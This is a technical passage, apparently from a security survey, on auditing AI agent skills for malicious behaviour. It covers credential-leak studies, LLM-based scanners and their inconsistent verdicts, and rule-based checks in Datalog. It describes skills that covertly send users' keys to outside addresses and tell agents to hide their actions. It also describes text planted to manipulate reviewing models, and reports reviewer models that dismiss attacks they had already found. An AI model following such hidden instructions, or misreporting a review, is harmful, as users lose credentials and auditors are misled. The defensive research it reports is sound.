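| Consequential actions have a gate | No gate | No gate | No |

Comparing permissions would not distinguish the two skills either, because both request access to the same folder, key and network. The destination test matters most, and it requires information from outside the package about who owns the address.

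### Mismatches in honest packages

Descriptions and code often disagree without malice. He and colleagues had two reviewers independently read all 4,556 skills with code in their collection. The reviewers found 428 (9.4%) inconsistent. In another 24.3%, the description was only less detailed than the code. SkillScope had also caught 413 of the inconsistent skills. The largest group of these, 212 skills, used credentials and sent them to outside services without disclosing it. That group includes skills whose descriptions mention the service but not the credential, which is a much smaller fault than sending the credential to an unknown party.

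Shi and colleagues found a similar rate in tool servers. Their checker extracts each tool's code and has a language model compare it with the description. It marked 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent. In a manual review of 400 results, 8 of the 200 flagged tools turned out to be consistent. The most common fault, found in 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. That can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, but it seldom helps an attacker. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or a little under 3% of the tools that had a description to check.

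Confirmed malice was far rarer in Liu and colleagues' collection than mismatches were in He and colleagues', although the populations differ because He and colleagues counted only skills with code. An auditor who treated every mismatch as malicious would mostly accuse careless authors. A mismatch is a reason to ask the author for an explanation or a correction, and the urgency depends on what the undeclared behaviour could do.

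### Earlier comparisons on Android

Researchers first tried this kind of comparison on phone apps. Android apps request permissions, for example to use the microphone or read the user's location. In *WHYPER*, Pandita, Xiao and colleagues (2013) used natural-language processing to link sentences in an app's description to the permissions it requested, to check whether the description gave users a reason to expect them. In slides on the method, co-author Xie (2016) gives the example of a phone-call recorder, which users expect to record audio. The method covers permissions that protect things users understand, which he argues a description should discuss. Yang, another co-author, reports an evaluation on about 600 descriptions in *Towards Improving Mobile Application Security by Enhancing User Perceptions of Application Behaviors* and considers the results very promising.

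WHYPER needs a description that explains the permission. CHABADA, which Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) presented in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, instead learns what is normal from similar apps. As Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014) describe it, the method starts with a collection of apps presumed benign, finds the topics of their descriptions and groups apps with similar topics. It then records which sensitive system functions each group uses and reports the apps that deviate from their group. A weather app that sends text messages stands out, although the same behaviour is normal for a messaging app.

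Gorla and colleagues applied CHABADA to more than 22,500 apps. It flagged 56% of malware that was new to it, without using any known malware patterns. In a talk the next year, *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors*, Gorla (2015) put the figure at over 70%.

Both ideas apply to agent extensions. An auditor can look for the sentence that justifies an operation, and can compare an invoice skill with other invoice skills when the description is unhelpful. But both methods mainly automate the test of whether the purpose needs an operation. The twin passes that test because its description explains the network access and it uses the same functions as honest invoice skills. Permissions and function names don't show who receives the data. Android also enforces its permissions, whereas nothing in the skill format restricts a skill to what it declares.

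### When text and code must be read together

Some faults arise only from the combination of instructions and code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose instructions have the agent pass the user's credential to a function, which forwards it to an undeclared address. The instruction looks reasonable to someone who reads only the text, and the code alone doesn't show what the user expected.

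The study drew a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP registry, taken on 12 February 2026. A search for credential-related terms eliminated 8,343, and further rules for the text and the code reduced the rest to 3,156 candidates.

The researchers ran each candidate skill in an isolated container with Claude Code and uniquely marked fake credentials. They ran it three times with an ordinary request and three times with a task that made the skill process text containing an attacker's instructions. They saw signs of a leak in 1,427 skills. Three reviewers then compared the documentation of each of these skills with its recorded behaviour. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills and judged 437 of them careless and 83 malicious.

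The other 907 skills had also repeatedly sent credentials out during ordinary runs, but the reviewers cleared them because the developers had declared the transfers and the skills needed them to work. An auditor who looked only at the traffic, and not at its purpose, would have suspected all 1,427 skills, though nearly two thirds were benign.

In the study, 397 of the 520 confirmed cases (76.3%) could be identified only by reading the instructions and code together. Another 107 were visible in the code alone and 16 in the instructions alone. Many of the leaks came from debugging statements. One Google Workspace skill, for example, printed the user's login tokens. In an ordinary program, the tokens might have stayed on the developer's screen, but an agent puts a script's output into the model's context, where an attacker who can get text to the model may be able to extract them.

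A code scanner could still catch some of the leaks in the 76.3%, since a rule can find a print statement that contains a token, and the study's code analysis alone identified 2,847 of the 3,156 candidates. The reviewers needed the text mainly to judge whether a transfer was legitimate and what would lead the agent to trigger it. The overall rate of 3.1% is probably too low, because skills without a listed keyword never reached the sandbox and the code analysis did not follow secrets copied from one variable to another. All the skills came from a single registry.

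The study counts exposure as a leak only when the recipient or channel is "neither declared by nor required for" the stated function. A skill's author could therefore avoid the label by declaring a transfer that the skill doesn't need. An auditor concerned about excessive access has to check separately whether each transfer is disclosed and whether it is needed.

### Purposes that give the auditor little to check

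A vague description doesn't tell the auditor what the extension should be allowed to do. "Process local files" could cover searching, renaming or deleting them. Shi and colleagues tested their checker on 40 examples of each of seven kinds of inconsistency. It caught only 26 of the 40 vague descriptions, but at least 38 of 40 in every other category. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. In such cases the auditor should record that the purpose is missing and ask the author for one, rather than infer a purpose from the code and then check the code against it. Inconsistent declarations are also why SkillsMetric gives its capability check so little weight.

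A false description can still match the code, as it would if the twin's author wrote that totals go to "our reporting partner". SkillScope treats the description as the limit on what the code may do and doesn't judge intent, so it probably wouldn't flag the twin. The auditor could still ask why adding up invoices requires a partner and who that partner is.

Broad purposes are harder to check against, because almost any behaviour can seem to fit them. Ou and colleagues point out that network access and command execution are normal for a skill that deploys software, but not for one that edits documents. Their system missed 26.3% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed, and its remaining errors were mainly cases where the behaviour could look consistent with the declared function. One malicious skill in the credential study offered "system administration tasks". Its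 script copied the user's private SSH key to an outsider, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency. Administrators handle keys and run powerful commands, so the auditor has to break the purpose into particular tasks, none of which would require giving an outsider the private key.

An extension can download and run code that isn't in the package at the time of the audit. This was the most common pattern in the malicious skills Liu and colleagues studied, accounting for 159 of 632 labelled instances. An auditor can read the code at an address, but the address's owner may change it later. Unless the package specifies the exact content it will accept, the auditor can validate only the decision to trust that address.

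Other behaviour runs only on a certain date, under a certain setting or after a particular request. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 suspicious skills that their 60-second test runs had not confirmed as malicious. In 93.2% of them, they found triggers that had not fired, though they classed only 1.9% of the skills as missed attacks. Reading the code can reveal a condition that a short run never meets, but the auditor still has to work out what would happen if it were met.

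### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem also limits automatic checks of behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. The theorem covers whether a program ever sends invoices to an undeclared address, if we count network requests as part of the program's output. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a file contains the word "password".

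A perfect detector for undeclared invoice transfers is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program P, someone could build a new program that first runs P with no network access and then, if P stops, sends the invoices to an undeclared address. The new program makes the transfer exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector could determine whether P stops.

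The theorem rules out a single method that always finishes and is right about every program, but an auditor can still settle particular cases. If an invoice script is 40 lines long, makes one web request to a fixed address and loads no other code, the auditor can read it and see where it sends data. A registry can also refuse packages that its tools can't analyse, which turns an undecidable question about all programs into a manageable one about simple programs.

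Automatic tools work within the theorem's limits by accepting some errors or leaving some cases undecided. An analysis that includes every flow that might occur can prove that a forbidden one is absent, but it also reports some flows that never happen. An analysis that reports only observed flows avoids those false alarms but can miss real transfers. SkillScope can also return "uncertain" when evidence is insufficient, and the auditor can then open the file or refuse the package.

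Rice's theorem applies to programs, so it doesn't directly cover prose that a language model interprets. Prose is hardly easier to check, though, because the same sentence can lead different models to take different actions. For code, ordinary gaps in the tools often matter more than the theorem. SkillScope missed 15 inconsistent skills, 14 of them because its keyword rules didn't recognise how the code performed an operation, such as calling an outside service through that service's own software library. Its developers can reduce such misses by writing more rules.

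## Using a language model as the reviewer, and how far to trust its verdict

To compare a package's purpose with its behaviour, somebody has to read its prose and code together, and registries receive far more packages than people can read. Many therefore use a model reviewer, a language model that reads a package and judges whether it is safe. In the comparison of six scanners by Yang and colleagues, every configuration with a model beat every configuration without one on F1, which combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1:

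F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The configurations that used a model scored between 0.793 and 0.943, and those without one scored between 0.139 and 0.771. Even the best configuration missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can also give different verdicts on the same package.

### One question over the whole package

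The simplest design puts every file into one prompt and asks whether the package is malicious. *LatentTriad* (2026) uses such a reviewer as a baseline. The prompt tells the model to act as a security auditor, gives it the package's text between two markers, and permits a one-word answer, "Malicious" or "Benign". The program doesn't wait for the model to write the word. It reads the scores, ℓ, that the model assigns to the two words as possible next words, and converts them into a probability:

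p(Malicious) = exp(ℓ(Malicious)) / (exp(ℓ(Malicious)) + exp(ℓ(Benign)))

If the scores were 2.0 for "Malicious" and 2.2 for "Benign", the probability would be 0.45. An auditor can rank packages by this number but can't check it, because it comes without a file, a line or a reason. Cisco's scanner also sends the skill in a single prompt, but it has the model return a list of findings, each with a category, a severity and an explanation.

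Language models given plain prompts miss many attacks. *SkillVetBench* (2026) tested two such prompts on 78 malicious and 22 benign skills. The prompt without examples missed 26% of the malicious skills, and the one with a few examples missed 22%. SkillVetBench's own judge, which rates several kinds of risk, made no mistakes on the same 100 skills. But 22 benign skills are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A reviewer that wrongly flags 10% of benign skills would still have about a one-in-ten chance of flagging none of the 22.

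### Separate questions with combined answers

Hou (2026), in *SkillSieve*, splits the review into four questions, which the system sends to a model in parallel. Each answer has a weight:

- Intent alignment (0.35): do the instructions match what the name and description claim?
- Permission justification (0.25): does the stated purpose call for the credentials, files, network access and programs that the skill requests?
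- Covert behaviour (0.25): do the instructions tell the agent to hide actions, suppress error reports or bypass safety mechanisms?
- Cross-file consistency (0.15): do the scripts do what SKILL.md describes, and nothing undeclared?

Every prompt contains the whole skill and any alerts from a rule-based first layer. For each of the four questions, the model must return a risk score from 0 to 1, quotations as evidence and a rating. The system then calculates a weighted sum of the four scores. If the total is 0.4 or more, it sends the skill to a jury of models.

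Under these weights, no single answer can send a skill to the jury, because even the maximum score for intent alignment adds only 0.35. Suppose a model gives the malicious invoice skill 0.6 for intent, 0.2 for permissions, 1 for covert behaviour and 0 for consistency. The consistency score is 0 because the skill's instructions and script name the same wrong address. The total is 0.51, which is enough to send the skill to the jury. Without the instruction to keep quiet, the total would be 0.26 and the skill would not reach the jury, though it would still send the user's key to a stranger. An auditor who borrows Hou's questions should escalate whenever any one answer comes with strong evidence.

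The jury consists of three models from different companies: Kimi 2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek-V3. Each receives the skill, the rule alerts and the answers to the four questions, then votes "safe" or "malicious" and gives its evidence. A unanimous vote is final. If the jurors disagree, each reads the others' reasoning and must respond to the counter-arguments when keeping or changing its vote. Two matching votes then decide the verdict, and a person reviews any skill without a majority.

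Hou tested the questions on 400 ClawHub skills, 89 of them malicious. Hou used the same model, Kimi 2.5, for the single question and the four questions, and ran it only on skills that the first layer had flagged.

| Method | Malicious caught (of 89) | Benign flagged (of 311) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based first layer alone | 88 | 63 | 0.733 |
| First layer, then one broad question | 53 | 0 | 0.746 |
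| First layer, then four questions | 76 | 25 | 0.800 |

With the four questions, the model caught 23 more malicious skills than with the single question, but it also raised 25 more false alarms. It made 38 errors in total with the four questions and 36 with the single question. The four questions are worth using only where a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary review.

One trading skill shows how the separate questions help. When asked a single question, the model accepted the skill as legitimate automation that used documented services. When asked separately about permissions and covert behaviour, it found that the skill requested an OpenAI key despite having no AI function, and that its instructions suppressed transaction logging. In another of Hou's examples, the intent question led the model to identify a skill for identity checking that instructed the agent to collect and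 send private keys. This example is weaker because the jury later failed to settle the skill's classification, and the human annotator had also found it hard to classify.

The test labels also depend partly on the system under test. Hou compared the first layer's verdicts with those of another rule-based scanner, ClawVet, and a person decided only the 157 cases where the two disagreed. A malicious skill that both scanners missed therefore counts as benign, so the true recall is probably lower than the recall in the table. In a revised version, Hou reports an F1 of 0.929 on 390 skills, but the test set changed too, so changes to the system may not explain the whole improvement.

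Splitting the review can also leave gaps between the parts. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has three specialised model analysers, which are prompted not to report patterns that its static rules cover. The rules don't catch every such pattern, though, and Yang and colleagues counted 134 misses in which neither the rules nor the model found the malicious content. It is safer to let the questions overlap and remove duplicate findings afterwards.

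### An agent that explores the files

A single prompt gives the model everything at once, whether or not it matters. AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's open-source scanner, which ClawHub also runs on its skills, instead lets a model decide what to read next. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe the process:

1. A program indexes the package and lists its entry points, installation scripts, dependencies, outside addresses and executable files.
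2. A quick search looks for signs of risk, such as reads of credential files or encoded text that a script decodes and runs. The matches only tell the auditing agent where to look and don't count as findings.
3. The agent lists folders, opens files, searches for patterns and decodes hidden text. It compares what it finds with the skill's declared purpose.
4. The system classifies the skill as normal, suspicious or malicious. For each finding it reports the location, the reasoning, the category of risk, the severity and a suggested fix.

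The agent never runs the skill. It can open only files in the skill's folder and use only approved tools, and the system limits the size of file reads and truncates very long outputs. The agent can also look up web addresses and file hashes in Tencent's threat intelligence service. For the malicious invoice skill, it could read the description, follow the instructions to the script and then check the address in the script. But the service may have no reputation data on a new address, and the agent would still have to work out that the address doesn't belong to the accounting service.

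Tencent's team writes the detection criteria in ordinary language. Each criterion defines a fault, describes the code that signals it and lists the conditions under which the model must not report it. The team needs these exclusions because its model auditors tend to report too much. But exclusions can filter out real attacks. Yang and colleagues found 120 misses in which AI-Infra-Guard had detected the malicious content and then classified it as outside its scope.

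The intermediate verdict, "suspicious", is useful because the same evidence can fit an honest skill or a malicious one, and a reviewer with only two possible answers would have to guess. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the documentation for a commercial scanner still in beta, reserves that verdict for behaviour whose meaning depends on context the scanner doesn't have.

### Verdicts that change between runs

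Yang and colleagues ran each of four scanners three times on the same skills, with the same model (Qwen3.6) and settings. The table gives the share of skills whose verdicts differed across the three runs.

| Scanner | Lowest of seven collections | Highest of seven collections |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| skill-vetter | 2.5% | 33.3% |
| SkillSpector | 11.7% | 57.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 11.2% | 64.3% |

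All four scanners were least consistent on MalWild, the collection of real skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious. Yang and colleagues confirmed 95 of these as malicious and reclassified 34 as benign. A scanner that picked its verdicts at random, with even odds, would disagree with itself across three runs 75% of the time, and AI-Infra-Guard was not much more consistent than that on this collection.

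The overall scores hid changes in the verdicts on individual packages between runs. In 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and collection, F1 had a standard deviation of no more than 0.02. But a scanner that misses ten skills in every run can keep the same score while missing a different ten each time.

Model reviews of ordinary code vary as well. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models review ten small JavaScript projects five times each. They compared the results with 44 faults found by the scanner that their employer, Snyk, sells. A configuration that found one of these faults usually found it every time, with 134 of 158 such findings appearing in all five runs. Of the 161 findings not on Snyk's list, 80 appeared in only one run.

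In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model was consistent across three identical runs, though Gemini came close. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) had each model name the type of weakness in a piece of code three times. All three answers matched in 8% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because naming one of many types leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between "safe" and "malicious".

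Part of the variation comes from the number of choices a reviewer makes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on model-driven security testing, bounds the chance that two runs make all the same choices. If each of L choices has a probability of at most κ of being repeated, that chance is at most κᴸ, which is about 37% for 100 choices with κ = 0.99. Different choices can still lead to the same verdict, which may be why skill-vetter, an exploring agent, was steadier than SkillSpector. The paper recommends sorting files by fixed rules so that later stages always start from the same input, limiting the number of steps, and checking every output against a fixed format.

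The most direct remedy is to repeat the review. Cisco offers a mode that runs the model several times and keeps only the findings that a majority of runs report. If a single run flags a package with probability p, and the runs are independent, at least two out of three runs will flag it with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a model flags a benign package in 10% of runs, taking the majority verdict of three independent runs lowers the false alarm rate to 2.8%. But if it flags a malicious package in 40% of runs, the same vote lowers the detection rate to 35%. Majority voting makes the model's more likely verdict even more likely, so it helps only when the model is right more than half the time.

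It is better to treat a split as no verdict and send the package to a person. The malicious package with p = 0.4 then passes without human review only if all three runs clear it, which happens 22% of the time. The human review takes time. In the test by Yang and colleagues, this rule would have sent a person between 2.5% and 33.3% of the skills reviewed by skill-vetter, and up to 64.3% of those reviewed by AI-Infra-Guard. An auditor should measure this share before adopting a reviewer, because one whose verdicts often split saves little work.

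Repeating a scan produces new findings, but each extra run tends to add fewer. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python imaging library, each produced between 125 and 147 findings. On average, three runs recovered 76% of everything the ten runs found, and five recovered 86%. Repetition can catch a fault that the model happened to overlook, but not one that it lacks the knowledge to recognize or that is in code it was never given.

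#### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At temperature 0, the model always takes the highest-scoring word, but its output may still vary between runs because small numerical differences arise when a server processes several requests together. Yang and colleagues cite Cisco's own measurements, in which the verdict changed for 14% of skills over five runs at temperature 0. Hou also saw some variation at temperature 0.

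A perfectly repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In the one-word example above, the model gave "Malicious" a probability of 0.45. With ordinary sampling (a temperature of 1), it would return "Malicious" in about 45% of runs, so an auditor who repeated the question would notice the uncertainty. At temperature 0, it would return "Benign" every time, and repeating the question would no longer reveal the uncertainty, even though the model's underlying judgement was the same.

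Tal and colleagues found that a model can make the same mistake on every run. One project contained a function that appeared to query a database but only printed the text and returned an empty list. All 25 model runs on that project reported a database injection flaw, which could not exist because there was no database. In another project, all 25 runs reported an injection flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and this one was probably real. Because the runs agreed in both cases, the two findings could only be told apart by reading the code.

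### Dependence on the chosen model

Yang and colleagues tested each of the four designs with three models. Each cell gives the recall, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Scanner and design | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco: rules and one prompt | 95% / 18% | 94% / 18% | 88% / 17% |
| SkillSpector: rules and several questions | 69% / 7% | 86% / 10% | 94% / 22% |
| skill-vetter: exploring agent | 93% / 6% | 92% / 7% | 95% / 31% |
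| AI-Infra-Guard: exploring agent | 88% / 14% | 80% / 7% | 86% / 8% |

No design is best with every model. By F1, skill-vetter leads with Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, but SkillSpector leads with GPT-5.4. Changing the model often reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked nearly a third of the benign ones. Some false alarms came from a model's own standards for acceptable content. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill for lacking risk warnings and confirmation for live trades, which may be a fair criticism but isn't evidence of malice.

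The results of Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, also vary with the model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran it with nine models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark that their own laboratory built. Every model caught at least 94% of the malicious skills, but the false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the scanner caught 96% of the malicious skills. Yang and colleagues tested the same combination on a sample from that benchmark, and it caught 93%. On MalWild, however, it caught only 9 of the 95 malicious skills (9%), while Qwen3.6 caught 73%.

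The synthetic attacks in a benchmark often resemble each other and stand out from its benign skills. The benign skills in MalWild were ones that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious, so they are unusually hard to tell from malicious ones. An auditor should therefore test the exact combination of model, prompt and settings on labelled packages similar to the ones under review, including honest packages that handle credentials or run commands. The auditor has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. The models in the table will soon be out of date, and a newer model that is better in general may still have a higher false-positive rate on this task.

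### Content cut off by input limits

A model cannot judge text that is left out of its prompt. Cisco's scanner leaves out content that exceeds its size limits. Yang and colleagues examined 66 cases in which neither the scanner's rules nor the model detected the malicious content. In 39 of them, the scanner had left out the body of SKILL.md because it was too long. In such a case, a verdict of "no findings" is not evidence that the instructions are safe.

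Exploring agents can handle larger packages, but they have limits too. When the conversation in Tencent's auditor for tool servers grows too long, the system replaces the older parts with a summary and keeps only the latest exchanges word for word. This lets the auditor continue through a large repository, but the summary may omit a detail that looked harmless early on. In the invoice twin, that could be the web address the agent saw in the first file and needed to compare with the last file.

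An ordinary program should record how much of the extension the model received, instead of asking the model what it read. For each file, the program should log the size, how much text reached the model, and whether a summary later replaced that text. If a file is too long, the program can split it into overlapping parts and send the extension's declared purpose with each part. A final pass should then compare the operations, credentials and addresses from all parts, since an attack may span several files.

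The auditor shouldn't call a package safe if the model read only part of it, but shouldn't call it malicious for that reason either. Yang and colleagues found that skill-vetter, like Cisco's scanner, wrongly blocked benign skills in this way.

### Confident but wrong explanations

A model may find the malicious instruction and then dismiss it. Across the three models, this happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses and 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412. In about 90 cases for each scanner, the model's stated reason was that the package contained no executable code to carry out the instruction. An agent can follow a skill's prose without any code in the package, so this reasoning doesn't hold for skills, though it might for ordinary software.

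Other explanations treated delayed harm as no harm. One skill changed where the user's machine would get future software. The reviewer, skill-vetter, flagged that this could bring in tampered packages but passed the skill because the change itself did no direct damage. In another skill, skill-vetter found a command that downloaded and ran unverified code. It advised the user to remove the command before installing the skill, but its verdict still allowed the installation. DeepSeek-V4 treated a false prerequisite of the ClawHavoc kind as an ordinary installation step for the user.

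An auditor should require the model to give a file, a line number and an exact quotation for every finding. A program can then check that the quoted text appears there and reject the finding if it doesn't. This catches invented evidence but not bad reasoning. For example, the model could quote a line of code accurately but wrongly claim that it contains a database flaw.

The review should also separate what the package does from whether that is acceptable. For example, the model can record that a script sends an API key to a particular address. A fixed rule can then block the package, or send it to a person for review, unless someone has confirmed that the address belongs to the declared service. The model's reasons for leniency stay in the record but don't determine the outcome. Dismissed findings should stay there too, because in 29 of AI-Infra-Guard's misses, a relevant finding disappeared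 between an early stage and the final report without explanation.

Better evidence can also improve the model's judgement. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 each skill's files and a structured list of differences between the skill's declared and actual behaviour. On real malicious skills, the model reached an F1 of 0.68 with the list and 0.47 without it. The test included only 44 real malicious skills, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

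Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter's prompt that warned against the mistakes they had catalogued, including dismissing an attack the model had already identified. On 300 new skills from MalSkillBench, false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9, and missed attacks from 11 to 6. On a benchmark they had not used in their analysis, the same instructions helped GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4, but with Qwen3.6 the average number of missed attacks rose from 109 to 114 out of 154. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore not help another.

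### Errors shared by models that vote together

Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If three models each misjudge 10% of packages, independently, the majority misjudges 2.8%. If all three misjudge the same packages, the majority still misjudges 10%, and the unanimous vote makes the errors look more trustworthy.

Hou's revised test shows that a jury can agree on a mistake. The system had flagged all 55 malicious skills before the jury stage, but recall was 94.5% afterwards, so the jury had cleared three of them. At least two of the three jurors must have been wrong each time, even though the models came from different companies. The imaginary database flaw was also a shared error, but a less surprising one, because all five configurations used Claude models.

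Hou's jurors don't start independently either, because each reads the earlier answers before its first vote. If the model that answered the four questions described a transfer as routine, all three jurors would begin with that description. The debate makes them even less independent. Of the 18 borderline skills that reached the jury, 11 got a unanimous vote at once and 7 went to debate. In three of those seven, the dissenting juror switched to the majority's side. It may have found the others' evidence convincing or it may have just conformed, so agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement before it.

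An auditor who uses a jury should collect the first votes before any juror sees another model's analysis, and keep those votes in the record. Disagreement in the first votes is a reason to involve a person, even if the jurors agree after debate. The auditor should also run the jury on labelled packages and count how often all the jurors are wrong on the same package, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracy figures. A fourth model that fails on the same packages would help very little, while a fixed check of destinations or data flow is more likely to fail on different ones.

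### Protecting the reviewer from the package

A package can contain text written to influence the model that reviews it. The auditor's first defence is to treat everything it reads from the package as data, including SKILL.md, code comments and the output of any tool that reads them. AI-Infra-Guard instructs its auditor never to obey directives in this material, change its plan because of them or stop because of a claim in a file that the review is complete. The surrounding program adds stronger protection by passing tool output into the conversation only as material for analysis, with no way to create tasks or end the review.

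The instructions alone are not reliable, because a language model receives data and commands in the same form. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a prompt-injection finding on the grounds that SKILL.md contained trusted instructions, which is the wrong assumption for an audit.

The reviewer should therefore have as few permissions as possible. Yang and colleagues let skill-vetter read and search files but disabled its access to the shell, the web and any tool that writes files. A manipulated reviewer could still return a wrong verdict, but it couldn't run the package or send its contents elsewhere. The reviewer should also have no access to the auditor's credentials or to other packages.

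Requiring cited evidence makes a manipulated verdict easier to notice, especially if "safe" verdicts need evidence too. To call the invoice skill safe, a reviewer would have to quote the line that sets the destination and explain why the address is legitimate. JFrog's scanner checks the final results for completeness, consistency and correct format to detect whether a skill has manipulated one of the scanner's model agents. JFrog's documentation doesn't include a success rate for this check.

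The auditor needs a deterministic check that the model cannot overrule. *Behavioral Integrity Verification* describes a skill that contained an encoded reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the skill safe, but a fixed check replaced that label with the correct verdict. Cisco's scanner similarly lets its model add findings or raise their severity, but not delete findings from the static rules. Because the model can't delete these findings, the rules' false alarms also remain, so an override should cover only a short list of serious operations that legitimate packages rarely need.

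### A specification for a usable model review

The reviewing model needs the complete package, with a hash for every file and the user-facing description in a separate field. The prompt should also specify which agent will use the package, which accounts and tools that agent has, and which addresses belong to the declared service. For the first pass, the auditor should withhold other scanners' results from the model so that they don't influence its findings. The auditor can then ask the model to respond to each scanner alert in a second pass.

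The model should apply the five tests already used on the invoice skills, which cover necessity, destinations, the author's claims, concealment and approval gates. It should answer each one separately with "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". At least three independent runs are needed to show whether the answers are stable.

For each run, the output should contain:

- the answer to every question, with the file, line and exact quotation that support it
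- every use of a credential and every destination of data, with the evidence for who controls the destination
- each finding that the model considered and dismissed, with its reason
- the share of each file that the model read, as logged by the program
- the verdict ("safe", "suspicious" or "malicious"), which a fixed rule derives from the answers
- the model's version, its settings, a hash of the prompt and the unedited response

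In a separate study, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang et al. (2026) kept similar records for a panel of three model judges. They stored each raw response, the evidence extracted from it and the prompt's hash, so that anyone could trace a label back to its source.

A package should go to a person if any of these conditions holds:

- the runs, or the first votes of different models, disagree on a question or on the verdict
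- an answer is "cannot tell", or the verdict is "suspicious"
- the model did not read all the instructions and scripts
- a quotation does not match the file
- a deterministic check reports a serious operation and the model clears it
- the package contains text addressed to its reviewer
- the model recommends installation only after a change that nobody has yet made

A high confidence score from the model should not override any of these conditions. SkillSpector's second model pass keeps only findings it confirms with at least 0.6 confidence. Yang and colleagues counted 109 cases in which this filtering let through a malicious skill that the static rules alone would have blocked. The person who takes over should read the cited lines before the model's explanation, because a fluent explanation can make a bad line look ordinary.

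## Translating instructions into facts that fixed rules can check

A language model that reviews a package both reads and judges it, so an inconsistency in either task can change the verdict. In some newer tools, the model only translates the package's prose into short statements in a formal language, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to those statements. The same statements always produce the same findings, and an auditor can trace each finding back through them. But the translation still depends on a model, and the rules can check only the statements it produces.

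*Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner of the same name that works this way. It mainly looks for cases where input an attacker could control leads to a high-impact action without passing a safeguard the skill's author wrote down.

### Semia's fact language

Semia represents a skill as a list of facts. For example, `call(c1, a, net_read)` records that call c1 belongs to action a and reads from the network. An action is one thing the skill can do, and a call is one operation within it. The facts use a fixed vocabulary, so the model can't make up a new kind of operation or safeguard.

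| Facts about | What they record | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | The effect of each operation, and which operation follows which | Read or write files; read from or write to the network; run a program; evaluate code; write to a blockchain; sign cryptographically |
| Triggers | What starts an action | The model, on a user's request; an outside event; import; installation |
| Data flow | Which values a call takes in and produces | Any named value |
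| Targets | The address or path a call uses | Trusted, sensitive or unresolved, or no label |
| Secrets | Each credential, the values that hold it, and the actions allowed to use it | Any named credential |
| Gates | The safeguard on an action | Human approval, confirmation prompt, list of permitted items, budget limit |
| Claims | What the author promises | Read-only, local-only, no network, no execution |
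| Code | Signs of hidden behaviour | Obfuscated code, encoded binary, operation that runs only under a condition |

Four of the eight effects count as high-privilege: running a program, evaluating code, writing to a blockchain and signing. An ordinary web request doesn't count as high-privilege, even if it sends data out. Wen and colleagues chose the vocabulary to cover the operations they saw in 13,728 skills, most from the OpenClaw ecosystem. They can add a new effect or gate, but then they have to revise the rules that use it.

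### From a sentence to a finding

Semia's rules are written in Datalog, a language for facts and if-then rules. In a Datalog rule, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and an exclamation mark means "there is no fact that". The engine applies every rule to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new follows. It always finishes because the rules can only combine names that already appear in the facts. The engine checks a finite list of facts, not everything a program might do, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

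Wen and colleagues illustrate the translation with a tiny skill that fetches the latest dollar-euro exchange rate from an outside feed and signs a transaction with the value. It becomes eight facts:

```
skill(s)
action(a, s)
action_trigger(a, llm)
call(c1, a, net_read)
call(c2, a, chain_write)
call_next(c1, c2)
call_output(c1, body, v)
call_input(c2, msg, v)
```

The skill has one action, which the model starts when a user asks for it. The action's first call reads from the network, and its second writes to a blockchain. The second call takes the value v that the first returns, so the facts record that the fetched rate ends up in the signed transaction.

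Two of Semia's rules, shortened here to the effects in this example, are enough to find the danger:

```
tainted(V) :- call(C, A, net_read), !call_target_trusted(C),
              call_output(C, _, V).

unsafe(S, A, C) :- action(A, S), call(C, A, chain_write),
                   call_input(C, _, V), tainted(V),
                   !barrier_gate(A, human_approval).
```

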